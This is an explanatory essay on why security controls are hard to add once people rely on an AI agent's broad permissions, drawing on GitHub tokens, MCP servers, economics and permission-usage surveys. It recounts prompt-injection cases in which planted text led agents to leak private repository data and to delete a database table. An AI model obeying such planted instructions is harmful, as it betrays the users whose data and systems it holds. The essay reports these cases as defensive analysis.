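# Why security controls are hard to add once people depend on an AI agent's broad access

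## Agents, permissions and what it means to add a control late

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. A coding agent might read a bug report, edit the files and run the tests, while an office agent might search a mailbox and book a meeting. These actions require permissions, each of which is the right to perform one operation on one resource, such as writing to one code repository. People often give a new agent broad access, meaning permissions well beyond what its current task needs, because that is the quickest way to find out whether it is useful. Narrowing that access later is a retrofit, which means adding or tightening a security control after the system is in use.

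Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026), a guidance note for companies that deploy agents, warns that teams may grant an agent a broad owner or administrator role to get a pilot running, then never reduce its permissions once the workflow works. The usual explanation is that by then people depend on what the agent can do. That explanation combines several claims, which may not all be true.

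### Where an agent's authority comes from

Most of the systems that agents act on, such as code hosts, mail servers and cloud consoles, predate them. These systems check who is making a request and what that person or program may do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes two ways for an agent to pass those checks. The agent can act on a user's behalf, with the user's login or with a token, a digital credential that lets its holder use a set of permissions without a password. Or an administrator can give the agent its own identity and permissions, much as a company sets up an account for its backup software. Either way, the permissions are fixed when issued and are not visible to the part of the agent that plans its next step.

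Letting an agent borrow its user's token is easy because the user already has the access. But the agent also inherits all the access the user has accumulated over the years for unrelated reasons, and it becomes harder to tell who did what. Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or some mix. After an incident, the logs may then record which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call.

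Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a developer who connects a coding assistant to GitHub, a service that stores code in repositories. The connection runs through the GitHub MCP server, a program that presents GitHub's functions to an agent as a set of tools (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for such connections). The developer signs in with what GitHub now calls a classic personal access token. Such a token carries one or more scopes, which are named sets of permissions, and the example uses a very broad one called "repo". When GitHub (2022) introduced a narrower alternative, it described classic tokens as giving access to every repository and organisation that their user could access, with no required expiry date.

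With that token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can access. The developer then asks for a summary of the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, which takes two read-only tools in that repository.

The figure of two tools out of 40 understates the gap, because each tool can act on many resources. Elsewhere in the paper, Parkinson and colleagues imagine a user with 50 repositories. If every tool worked on every repository, the token would cover about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and producing the summary would require two of them.

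### Why the narrow token fails at the next task

A "fine-grained" GitHub token can grant read access to the issues of a single repository and nothing else private, which is enough for the summary. Then the developer asks the assistant to fix a failing build, meaning code that no longer compiles or passes its tests. The assistant now has to write code, which the token does not allow. The task after that may involve a different repository, which the token does not cover.

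GitHub's documentation page *Managing your personal access tokens* shows how much work it would take to issue a new token for each task. The developer opens a settings page and picks an expiry date, a resource owner, the repositories and the permissions. If the owner is an organisation that reviews such tokens, the new one can read only public material until an administrator approves it. Each token covers resources belonging to one user or one organisation, so a developer who works across three organisations needs three. Each user can have at most 50 fine-grained tokens. These tokens cannot be used to contribute to a public repository where the user is not a member, or to call the Checks API, an interface for the results of automated tests, which an assistant repairing a build might well need.

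The tools have also worked a little more smoothly with the broad token. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that its MCP server would read a classic token's scopes and hide any tool the token could not use, partly to prevent errors. With a fine-grained token, the server still showed every tool, and GitHub's API refused the forbidden calls. An agent with the narrower token could therefore discover a limit only by trying the tool.

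The same difficulty arises with agents that have their own identity. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role because its first job seems to need only that. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and someone grants broader write access than intended instead of redesigning the role. Repeated often enough, this produces permission creep, the gradual buildup of permissions as people add new ones without removing old ones. Microsoft calls the pattern common but gives no counts, and it sells identity-management products, so its account is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how widespread it is.

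### Least privilege, safe defaults and the harm in unused access

The classic token violates the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, as one of eight design principles for protecting data on shared machines. Their main reason was to limit damage, since a program without access to a file cannot ruin it by accident.

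Another of the eight, fail-safe defaults, holds that a system should deny access unless someone can justify permitting it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes design mistakes easier to notice. A legitimate user who is wrongly refused access will quickly complain, but a failure to forbid something may go unnoticed because it doesn't disrupt normal use. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, added that most users never change a default, so the default should be safe.

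That asymmetry explains much of the coding assistant example. The developer runs into the narrow token's limits on the second task of the day, while the broad token's unneeded permissions cause no trouble until something goes wrong.

Least privilege assumes that somebody knows what the job is. That is reasonable for a payroll program, but a general-purpose agent takes on a different job every hour and works out the steps as it goes. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for public comment, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The institute writes much of the guidance that other organisations follow on such questions, and they posed this one as an open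 problem.

Unused access does harm in two main ways. One is prompt injection, in which text planted in material an agent reads tricks it into following an attacker's instructions. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this on almost exactly the set-up above. The researchers, whose company sold security tools for agents, created a public repository and several private ones under a single account. They then posted an issue containing hidden instructions in the public repository, as any stranger could. When the account's owner asked the agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues, it read the planted text and copied data from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public one. The leaked data included the owner's salary and plans to move to South America.

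This was a staged demonstration on accounts the researchers controlled, and it required no bug in GitHub's software. The heise online article *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explained that the agent could reach the private data because it was working on the user's account. Security researchers have long called this kind of problem the confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses its own authority to do something for a party who has no right to it. The stranger who wrote the issue could not open the private repositories, but the agent could, and it acted on the stranger's text. Parkinson and colleagues note that a fine-grained token with read access to the one repository would have prevented the attack.

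An agent can also cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of an agent that automates a repair step and deletes something it should have left alone. As with an attack, how much can be lost depends on what the agent's credential allows.

### Three ways to add a control late

If the developer's employer decides that classic tokens are too dangerous for agents, it can change what access new users get, withdraw access people already have, or leave that access in place and check each action. These retrofits disrupt existing work to very different degrees, and GitHub's history includes examples.

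Grandfathering applies a new restriction to new users or resources while existing ones keep their old access. GitHub did this with GitHub Actions, its service for running automated jobs, which gives each job a built-in token. The token could long read and write by default, which GitHub (2023) judged too permissive. GitHub made read-only the new default but did not change the setting for existing enterprises, organisations or repositories. Existing jobs therefore kept working when the default changed. However, the new default reaches fewer new repositories than one would expect, because a new repository inherits the setting of the organisation that owns it. A repository created this year in an old organisation can still start with a read-and-write token if no administrator has changed the organisation's setting.

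In May 2025, after a warning in March, GitHub (2025) withdrew some of the access it had already granted to GitHub Models, its toolset for working with AI models. It began refusing requests from any fine-grained token or app that lacked a newly required permission, and owners had to update those tokens or their requests would fail. Classic tokens, which grant broader access, kept working, so the change disrupted people who had taken the trouble to use narrow tokens and didn't affect those using broad ones.

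Saltzer and Schroeder described this dilemma in 1975. When an owner revokes access to a file that somebody is using, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off immediately may severely disrupt their work. Access is much easier to revoke when nobody is using it. GitHub automatically removes personal tokens that have gone unused for a year, by which point removing them disrupts little if any work.

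One way to add a control late is to check each tool call before it goes through, while the assistant keeps its classic token. The check may be an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse the action, or a program that applies a rule. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the moment of the tool call is the right time to decide whether to allow it. They say the decision depends on whether the specific action falls within what a particular person delegated, which a valid token does not show.

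Invariant Labs proposed a rule of this type after its demonstration: one repository per session. The assistant could still summarise the issues and fix the build in the same repository, but the attack would fail when it tried to open a second one. A legitimate job that spanned two repositories would also fail. Confirmation prompts have a different weakness, which is that users can switch them off when they tire of them. Claude Desktop, the application used in the demonstration, asked by default for confirmation of each tool call, but Invariant Labs observed that many users had already chosen "Always Allow" and stopped watching. That choice creates an allow-rule, a saved setting that lets an agent take a class of actions without asking.

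### The claim in four links

The idea that controls are hard to add once people depend on an agent's broad access rests on four linked claims: early access is broad; work comes to depend on it; restricting it breaks that work, and users resist; and restriction therefore comes late, partially or not at all. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

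Early access is broad if agents hold more permissions on their first day than their tasks require. The classic token is a clear example, but users choose whether to use it, and a read-only default like the one GitHub adopted for new organisations is evidence of narrower early access. In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued joint guidance on agents with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. According to TechInformed, the agencies advise organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to begin with low-risk tasks. They probably gave this warning because some organisations do grant broad access, but it isn't evidence of how many. Organisations whose agents were already running in May had to retrofit controls to follow the advice.

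People may not depend on all of an agent's access. Workflow dependence means that regular work would fail or slow down if a permission were withdrawn. Our developer might come to rely on ten of the 40 tools, in three repositories. Removing the rest of the access would then disrupt no work, but it is hard to identify which permissions are unneeded. Builds do not fail every week, so write access would look unnecessary to someone reading a log from a week without failures.

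The third link, from a technical effect to a human reaction, does not always hold. People may put up with a breakage, or object to a restriction that breaks nothing. A restriction may also come with a substitute. Until June 2026, teams using GitHub's Agentic Workflows, in which an agent runs as an automated job, had to create and store a personal access token. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that they could use the built-in Actions token instead. An industry analyst quoted in *GitHub Removes PAT Requirement for Agentic Workflows* pointed out that this ties the agent's authority to a single run rather than to one developer's identity. The team also has one fewer credential to manage, so there is little reason to expect resistance.

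Controls can also come late for reasons other than dependence. In the sequence Microsoft warns of, the administrator role stays in place because nobody looks at it again, not because anyone fights to keep it. If neglect is the main cause, an automatic expiry date would solve much of the problem. If the cause is resistance, people would renew the access each time it was due to expire. Another possible cause is the lack of an adequate substitute, which fits GitHub's tokens fairly well. GitHub introduced fine-grained tokens in October 2022 while still fully supporting classic tokens. In March 2025, GitHub's *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025) listed jobs that fine-grained tokens still could not do, and stated the aim of eventually letting organisations disable classic tokens. The company's documentation recommends fine-grained tokens "whenever possible" but still lists six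 major gaps in what they can do.

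## Theories of why early broad access persists

Most of the theory relevant to the four links is older than AI agents. Economists developed it to explain insecure operating systems, unpopular trade reforms and the prices people put on coffee mugs. Software engineers added an observation about changing code that many programs share. Applying any of this to agents is an inference, and each argument covers only one or two of the links.

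### Shipping first and securing later

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that insecure software results at least as much from bad incentives as from bad engineering. His *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) starts from three features of software markets: a product is worth more to each user when more people use it, the first copy is expensive to make but later copies cost almost nothing, and customers find it costly to switch. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so vendors hurry to get in early. Anderson described their attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and called it perfectly rational.

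A platform also has to attract developers, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson's example was Windows NT, whose access controls were often irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator privilege or something equally dangerous. Mandatory security would have made the platform less valuable to the developers Microsoft most needed. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security*, a later survey of the field, describes how a vendor that has come to dominate its market may add more security than customers need, in a form that makes it harder for them to leave.

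This could apply to agents. A vendor whose agent needs one broad sign-in can show a customer something useful in minutes, while a rival that asks for five narrow tokens may never get the chance. The premise of a race is also plausible, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors.

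The premise of lock-in is less certain. MCP lets different agents use the same connections, and the Oxford economist Paul Klemperer found in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) that such compatibility often intensifies competition and cancels the advantage of a large customer base. This implies that if customers can move their connections to a rival, a vendor has less reason to expect that winning them early will bring profits later.

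Anderson's argument explains the first link, that early access is broad, and part of the fourth, that restriction comes late. It doesn't require anyone to depend on the excess access, because the vendor delays restriction to avoid losing customers during the race. The argument also implies that vendors eventually do restrict access. A phone maker that tightened permissions after winning its market would therefore fit the theory, but would also be evidence against the idea that late controls fail.

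The network-effects explanation also does not cover an employer that deploys an agent for its own staff and has no market to win. The team in Microsoft's warning just wants to get its pilot running, which can produce the same attitude.

### Control becomes expensive as harms become visible

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a more general problem in 1980. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. Those same steps make it hard to change.

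Collingridge's dilemma concerns the fourth link and largely assumes the second, workflow dependence. It fits agents imperfectly because Saltzer and Schroeder had already explained the harm in excess permissions in 1975. In Genus and Stirling's reading, Collingridge accepts that people can learn to avoid big mistakes from a class of similar decisions, even before anyone has operated the new technology. Half a century of decisions to run programs with administrator rights seems to be such a class.

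On an agent's first day, people don't know which permissions its work will need, so it is fair to grant broad access for the first week. They learn what it needs as logs accumulate, but narrowing access gets harder over the same period. After about a year, uncertainty is a poor excuse for broad access, but by then the access has become difficult to narrow.

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be escaped. He defined "control cost" as the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, and recommended options that keep it low. A token that expires after 30 days has a low control cost because correcting the mistake only requires not renewing it. If a dozen workflows share one broad token, the control cost is high because revoking the token stops all of them. Separate tokens would lower the control cost but require more administration, an example of the trade-off Collingridge saw between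 flexibility and economies of scale.

### Switching costs and the reluctance to give things up

By Klemperer's definition, a customer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment specific to its current seller that it would have to repeat with a new one. A team that has written instructions for its agent, connected a mailbox and learned where the agent goes wrong has made such an investment. Farrell and Klemperer (2007) write in *Coordination and Lock-In* that switching costs can bind customers, and sometimes whole markets, to early choices.

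This gives the second link a mechanism, but it doesn't obviously support the third, that users successfully resist restriction, because lock-in gives power to the vendor. Klemperer's typical pattern is "bargain-then-ripoff", in which vendors attract customers with low prices and charge high ones once the customers are captive. If broad access is the bargain, a vendor should find it safer to withdraw access from captive customers than to deny it to new ones. Grandfathering, which GitHub chose for its Actions token, does the reverse by letting existing customers keep access that new ones don't get. Lock-in can't explain that choice, and a wish to avoid breaking existing jobs explains it much better.

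Switching costs are a greater obstacle to narrowing broad access when the employer is the one attempting it. Changing permissions then means rewriting workflows, testing them and requesting new tokens. A team can rationally decide that the benefit doesn't justify this work and keep the existing access.

People also resist for reasons other than cost. *Anomalies* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an experiment that divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into three groups. "Sellers" received a coffee mug and said what price they would accept for it. "Buyers" said what they would pay for one. "Choosers" had no mug and decided, at each price, whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. The median value placed on the mug was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers.

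Sellers and choosers both had to decide whether to go home with a mug or with cash. The only difference was that the sellers already had the mug. The tendency to demand more for something one owns is called the endowment effect. Kahneman and colleagues attribute it to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. They estimate that, for small and moderate sums of money, people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains.

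Suppose a team with a narrower token would gain three units of security and lose two units of convenience. A team choosing on its first day would take the narrow token. A team that already has the broad one counts the lost convenience double, as four, and keeps what it has. But a team that already has the narrow token would keep it too, because switching would gain two units of convenience and the lost security would feel like six. Loss aversion helps to explain why a first choice persists, whatever it was. It contributes nothing to the first link, and if anything it strengthens the case for Saltzer and Kaashoek's safe defaults.

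In a survey of Californian electricity customers, most preferred the service they already had. They ranked six combinations of reliability and price, including their current one. Among customers with reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% wanted the less reliable service at a 30% discount. Among those with the less reliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had, and only 5.8% would pay 30% more for the better one. Kahneman and colleagues concede that the second group may have learned to cope with power cuts. Similarly, a team that refuses to give up an agent's write access may be biased towards the status quo or may need the access, and asking the team for its preference won't reveal which.

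Two further findings are relevant to how a company might introduce a restriction. In experiments by Samuelson and Zeckhauser, also reviewed by Kahneman and colleagues, the advantage of the status quo grew with the number of alternatives. GitHub's form for a fine-grained token offers many. In a survey about fairness, 71% of respondents thought it unfair for a car dealer to add $200 to the list price during a shortage, but only 42% objected when a dealer withdrew a $200 discount. Users might likewise accept the end of a clearly labelled trial more readily than the loss of what they regard as normal access, though nobody in these studies was asked about software.

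The bias also has limits. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* cites experiments in which it shrank or disappeared when people had few options, and others in which professional traders were less prone to it. Administrators who routinely issue and revoke tokens may be less prone to it too.

### Somebody relies on every behaviour

Hyrum's law is about shared libraries, which are code that many programs call. As stated in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, the law holds that every observable behaviour of a library, including its bugs, will eventually have some program depending on it. Fixing a bug can therefore break a program that relied on the old behaviour. The same applies to a permission that an administrator grants an agent by mistake. If the agent's calls succeed, someone may build a workflow on them, and correcting the mistake will then break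 the workflow.

The law applies only when many users use different things and nobody checks what they rely on. Under those conditions, it explains the second link for at least one user, and the technical half of the third. It doesn't help predict whether anyone will object.

A permission can become harder to withdraw, as Collingridge's account of control predicts, simply because the agent runs more workflows, even if the permission itself doesn't change. Suppose a company wants to withdraw one permission from an agent running 200 workflows, each with an independent 1% chance of needing it. The probability of breaking at least one workflow is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With only five workflows, the probability is about 5%, and it passes 50% at the 69th.

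The 87% chance of a breakage may overstate the problem, because the expected number of broken workflows is just two. Whether two breakages in 200 should stop the company depends on which workflows break. Payroll, unlike a weekly digest, probably can't wait until Monday. The 87% also assumes that workflows break independently. If staff copied the 200 workflows from 20 templates, and all ten copies of a template have the same needs, the chance of any breakage falls to about 18%, but each failure breaks ten workflows at once.

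Studies of real libraries give the law mixed support. *Understanding API Usage and Testing* (Zaki and Cadar, 2025) examined 21 popular C libraries and 3,061 client programs on GitHub, and found that most of the libraries had functions no client used. The percentage of unused functions did not vary with the number a library offered. This counts against the strictest reading of the law, although the study covered only functions, not every observable behaviour, and only the clients in its database. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (2023) found that 96.9% of breaking changes in Go libraries did not affect client programs.

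Breakage looks more common when measured by clients instead of changes. *Breaking Bad?* (2021), a study of Java libraries, reported that 6.0% to 18.4% of clients would break if their developers upgraded a library they used, depending on the group of upgrades. The Go and Java results are compatible because one upgrade can contain many harmless changes and still break a client with a single harmful one.

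A figure about defaults may be the most relevant, because much broad access starts as a default and programs rely on defaults without naming them in their code. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites earlier work in which changes to default values in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, affected 35% of the clients analysed. The figure covers only one library, and an agent may react differently from an ordinary program. A program usually fails when a function it calls has been removed, but an agent that is refused access may find another way to do the job. Withdrawing a permission could therefore break fewer workflows than the library studies suggest, or lead the agent to use a worse method in some of them.

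### Why teams may reject a restriction that would help most of them

A company could reject a worthwhile restriction even if its staff were rational and not attached to what they owned. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) asked why governments so often fail to adopt trade reforms that would leave a majority better off. They attributed this to uncertainty about who would gain, an explanation that applies easily to agents.

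Let 100 teams vote on a restriction. Forty know that it will help them by one unit each, perhaps because they handle sensitive data and worry about leaks. Of the other 60, 20 will gain one unit and 40 will lose one, but none of them knows which group it is in. Each therefore expects

(20 × 1 + 40 × (−1)) / 60 = −1/3

of a unit, and votes no. The restriction fails by 60 to 40, although 60 teams would have gained and the company as a whole would have been 20 units better off.

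The failure also tends to last. Since the company never tries the restriction, no team learns how it would have fared, and everyone has the same reason to vote no next year. Voters can more easily correct the opposite mistake of adopting a reform that hurts most of them. In an example from Fernandez and Rodrik, a reform gives 30% of people a gain of 0.3 each and the other 70% a loss of 0.067. Ten per cent know beforehand that they will gain, and the remaining 90% each expect a gain of 0.015, so everyone votes in favour. Once people discover whether they gain or lose, the majority can repeal it. This biases outcomes towards the status quo, because reforms that hurt the majority get repealed while rejected reforms that would have helped it stay rejected.

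This explains how the fourth link can end in no restriction at all. It also adds to the third link, because one in three of the teams that voted no would have been happier with the restriction.

The economist Antonio Ciccone disputed the general conclusion in a 2004 comment on *Resistance to Reform*, showing that uncertainty can also help a reform pass and survive, even in Fernandez and Rodrik's own model. In the example of the 100 teams, if the 40 confident teams were as uncertain as everyone else, each team would expect to gain 0.2 of a unit, and the restriction would pass unanimously. It fails in the original example because some teams know their position and the rest don't.

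Ciccone also points to work by Coate and Morris, who argued that people adapt to a policy once it exists and then press to keep it. Teams that build workflows around broad access likewise press to keep it. They would also defend a restriction if it lasted long enough for them to rebuild their workflows around it.

Companies seldom vote on permissions, but Fernandez and Rodrik say their result holds without a vote, as long as people who care more about the outcome have no costless way to gain more influence over it. They also describe how authoritarian governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opened their economies to trade against the wishes of businesses, which later became the policy's strongest defenders. A head of security with enough authority could similarly impose controls that users oppose, with less at stake.

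A gentler option is for the company to give teams the missing information by first logging what the restriction would block, without blocking it. The 20 future winners could then see that they would benefit, and the vote would become 60 to 40 in favour. Compensating the losers is difficult because, as Fernandez and Rodrik warn, the majority may have an incentive to break a promise of compensation once the reform is in force. Teams offered a fast route to exceptions might therefore reasonably doubt that it will stay fast.

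### When somebody else pays for the harm

All of these arguments assume that the people deciding about access care about the harm it can do. Often they bear only part of that harm, and the rest falls on outsiders, which economists call an externality. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might spend $100 on software to protect themselves from attack, but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft.

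*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies keep the immediate gains from deploying agents whose work nobody has verified, while the costs fall on society or arrive later. Those costs include security debt, meaning known weaknesses left to be fixed later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that agents repeat their mistakes. A clerk who misreads a web page places one bad order, but an agent keeps placing them until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent. These orders may affect the supplier, its rivals and workers who use the wrong part, without their consent.

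*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of agents that use people's accounts, writes the cost to the platform and third parties as

K = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i)

where ρ₀ is the baseline risk, i is investment on the agent's side and ρ₁ is how well that investment reduces risk. If ρ₀ is 100 and ρ₁ is 1, the first unit of investment cuts the cost from 100 to 50 and the second cuts it to 33. Whoever pays for the investment gets none of that benefit if the whole cost falls on others, and so will tend to invest too little.

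Externalities help explain why demand for narrow access is weak at the start and slow to grow later, but they don't fit every case. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the private data belonged to the account owner, who had a strong reason to protect it. Such externalities may more often arise within a company, where one team benefits from the agent's speed and the security department deals with the consequences.

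Incentives can also change. Anderson compared countries' rules on disputed withdrawals from cash machines. American banks had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof fell on the customer. Banks in those three countries became careless. American banks spent less on security but used the money more effectively, and they suffered much less fraud. The complacency elsewhere eventually ended when fraud became too widespread to ignore. Publicity can also push companies to improve security, though less strongly. Anderson and Moore cite research showing that vendors fixed flaws faster after public disclosure, although attacks also increased.

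The incentives can also reverse once a platform is dominant, because it no longer has to attract developers and may profit from controls that make it harder for customers to leave. Some of the pressure to add controls can come from customers who have seen a rival suffer a breach, without a change in the law.

Liability may be harder to apply to agents than to cash machines. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that if the provider of an AI model were liable for accidents, it might pass the cost on to the firms that use the model through higher fees. Blame is also hard to prove, because a harmful order may result from a misleading web page, the model that followed it and the authority that someone gave the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that no liability rule can work without a record that lets a court divide up the blame. Microsoft complains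 that logs often fail to show who authorised a call, which suggests that many companies don't have such a record.

### What it would take to tell the explanations apart

The models show that broad access can persist under certain premises, but not how often those premises hold. The 1% chance in the workflow example and the units in the vote are invented. The two-to-one ratio for losses was estimated for money, and nobody knows whether it also holds for write access. Klemperer found little convincing evidence from real markets about whether switching costs raise profits, even though the subject is established.

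The persistence of broad access does little to show which of these theories is right, because they all predict it, and so does simple neglect. If loss aversion is strong, teams will object to losing permissions they have never used, whereas if the obstacle is workflow dependence, they won't notice the loss until something breaks. A company could test this by withdrawing idle permissions and counting complaints and failures separately.

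Anderson's argument implies that a vendor is likely to tighten its defaults after it wins its market, even if this disrupts many old workflows. Fernandez and Rodrik's argument implies that support for a restriction is likely to rise after a trial. For Hyrum's law, it would be useful to measure how many permissions go unused, how many workflows fail when a permission is removed, and whether those workflows fail together.

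## Measurements of permissions granted and never used

Most figures on the number of unused permissions come from companies that sell tools for finding and removing them. One example is Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which found that cloud identities use only 1% of the permissions they hold. An identity is any account that can act in a cloud service, whether it belongs to a person, an application or a script. The figure, which Parkinson and colleagues repeat, draws on more than 500 risk assessments across Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

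### Why cloud accounts score so low

The 1% figure depends heavily on how many permissions the identities had. The three clouds offered over 40,000 different permissions, and more than half of the identities were "super admins" with access to everything. A super admin whose job was varied enough to use 400 permissions would still have used only about 1% of them. Over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. If the 1% is a simple average over all identities, the active ones used at least 2.5% of their permissions on average.

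An agent with its own account most resembles what Microsoft calls a workload identity, an identity that belongs to software. Workload identities outnumbered human identities ten to one. They used less than 5% of the permissions granted to them, and more than 80% of the workload identities were inactive.

Other vendors report similar figures. According to Dark Reading's *Cloud apps still demand way more privileges than they use*, the security company Permiso found in 2022 that users and roles used 5.3% of their permissions. Products that companies had bought to check their cloud security used only slightly more, at 11%. Palo Alto Networks examined over 680,000 identities in more than 200 organisations and found that 99% had permissions they did not use. This is a much weaker result than Microsoft's similar-sounding one, because it counts an identity with one unused permission the same as one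 with 40,000.

These companies all studied their own customers or prospects, and they all benefit from an alarming number. The direction of any sampling bias is hard to know, because organisations that pay for an assessment may be unusually careful or may have sought help because their access was badly managed. But even if the 1% figure for permissions used were ten times too low, 90% of permissions would still be unused.

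The vendors' figures are much less reliable as evidence of change over time. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. The 1% figure followed two years later, and Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* gave 2%, for 209 million identities. The security company Sysdig, as reported in Digitalisation World's *Companies prioritise convenience and speed over security*, saw usage fall from 10% to 2% between one annual report and the next. A change in customers or method seems a likelier explanation than a real drop of four-fifths in a year.

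The number of different permissions in Microsoft's data rose by 22% in a year, to 51,000, as cloud providers released new services. A role that covers every permission would have gained about 9,000 in that time without anyone asking for them.

### GitHub's workflows, counted by outsiders

Academic researchers can check GitHub permissions themselves because the files that configure its automated jobs, called workflows, are often public. As Parkinson and colleagues note, Koishybayev and co-authors reported in 2022 that 99.8% of 447,000 workflows were over-privileged. The figure measures how few workflows narrowed the default permissions. Only about 900 set any permissions at all, and the rest ran with write access to the repository's code. The repositories came from records ending in July 2021, and GitHub had introduced finer-grained permissions only that year. The 99.8% therefore shows how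 common the broad default was before most developers had a reason to reconsider it.

Later work suggests that some developers did start setting permissions. Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, found that 71.2% of 382 workflows set no permissions, so 28.8% set them, compared with 0.2% in the older data. The sample came from active projects with at least ten stars, whose developers may be more careful than average. Abrokwah and Ghaleb also treat every workflow that sets no permissions as having full write access, which has not been safe to assume since GitHub changed its default.

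Abrokwah and Ghaleb found that the common security failings were lines missing from the workflow files, and that developers rarely did anything actively dangerous. Only 4.7% of the workflows inserted secrets directly into commands, and none used a trigger that gives outsiders' code extra privileges. The pattern looks more like neglect than like developers defending access they need.

*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) uses a stricter test. A job is a series of steps that share one token, and many of the steps run third-party code. The test counts a job as over-privileged if any step held a permission that only another step needed. Moazen and colleagues have since updated their data with 12,915 jobs from popular repositories, collected in October 2026, and 46.3% of these were over-privileged. This is not an improvement on 99.8%, because a job can fail the test even if its author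 listed exactly the right permissions. Among the 6,175 jobs with several steps whose needs were known, 97% failed.

They also ran 39 of the flagged jobs and recorded what each step did. Of these, 38 (97%) were over-privileged, meaning at least one step left some of the job's permissions unused. The number fell to 14 (36%) when they ignored three read permissions that expose nothing private on a public repository. In a separate set of 42 over-privileged jobs, they rated 59% of the excess permissions as high or critical risks, mostly because those permissions allowed changes to code or pull requests.

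### Employees who never open the application

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* extended this kind of measurement to ordinary office software. Oso, which sells access-control software, and Cyera, a data-security company, analysed 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers, or about 1,500 per worker. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of these permissions.

Much of the unused access belonged to people who did not use the software at all. In most applications, only four workers in 100 did anything during the 90 days. Those workers used 17% of their permissions, which is a better guide to the excess access in an active account.

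The 17% figure overstates how much of their access workers use, because Oso counts a permission as fully used if a worker exercises it once. Someone who can read 1,000 documents and opens one is counted as having used all of their read permission. Counted by individual record, workers touched 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. The distinction matters for agents because a coding assistant that reads issues in one repository counts as using its read permission, even if its token also gives access to 49 others.

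Oso says its sample consists of companies that already take security seriously enough to buy tools for it. It also warns that an agent with an employee's account could reach all the same records in seconds, but describes this as an illustration. Its measurements are still a problem for the idea that access stays broad because people depend on it. If 96 people in 100 never open an application, their work can hardly depend on their permissions in it, yet they keep those permissions.

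### Agent tool servers ask for more than their code uses

The closest measurements for agents compare the access users are told to give a tool server with what its code can do. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) searched 10,862 MCP servers and found 272 that connect agents to SQL databases, the most common kind of database for business records. They obtained the code for 254 of these and compared the access users were instructed to grant each server with the operations in its code, using three levels of access (read, write and administer).

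In 207 cases (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher permission level than the code appeared to need. The instructions for 47 servers specified complete control of the database, although 31 of those servers had only commands to read data and add new rows. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account for reading three tables of metadata.

Ma and colleagues also demonstrated the danger by giving an administrative credential to a reporting tool that was only supposed to read data. After they fed the agent misleading text, it deleted a table of users' names and email addresses, and the database accepted the command as legitimate.

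These figures do not measure actual use, and some users will have ignored the instructions and created a narrower account. Some servers also let the agent write its own database commands, so one cannot tell from the code everything the agent might need to do. But most people decide at setup how much access to grant, so the 81.5% is good evidence that early access is broad.

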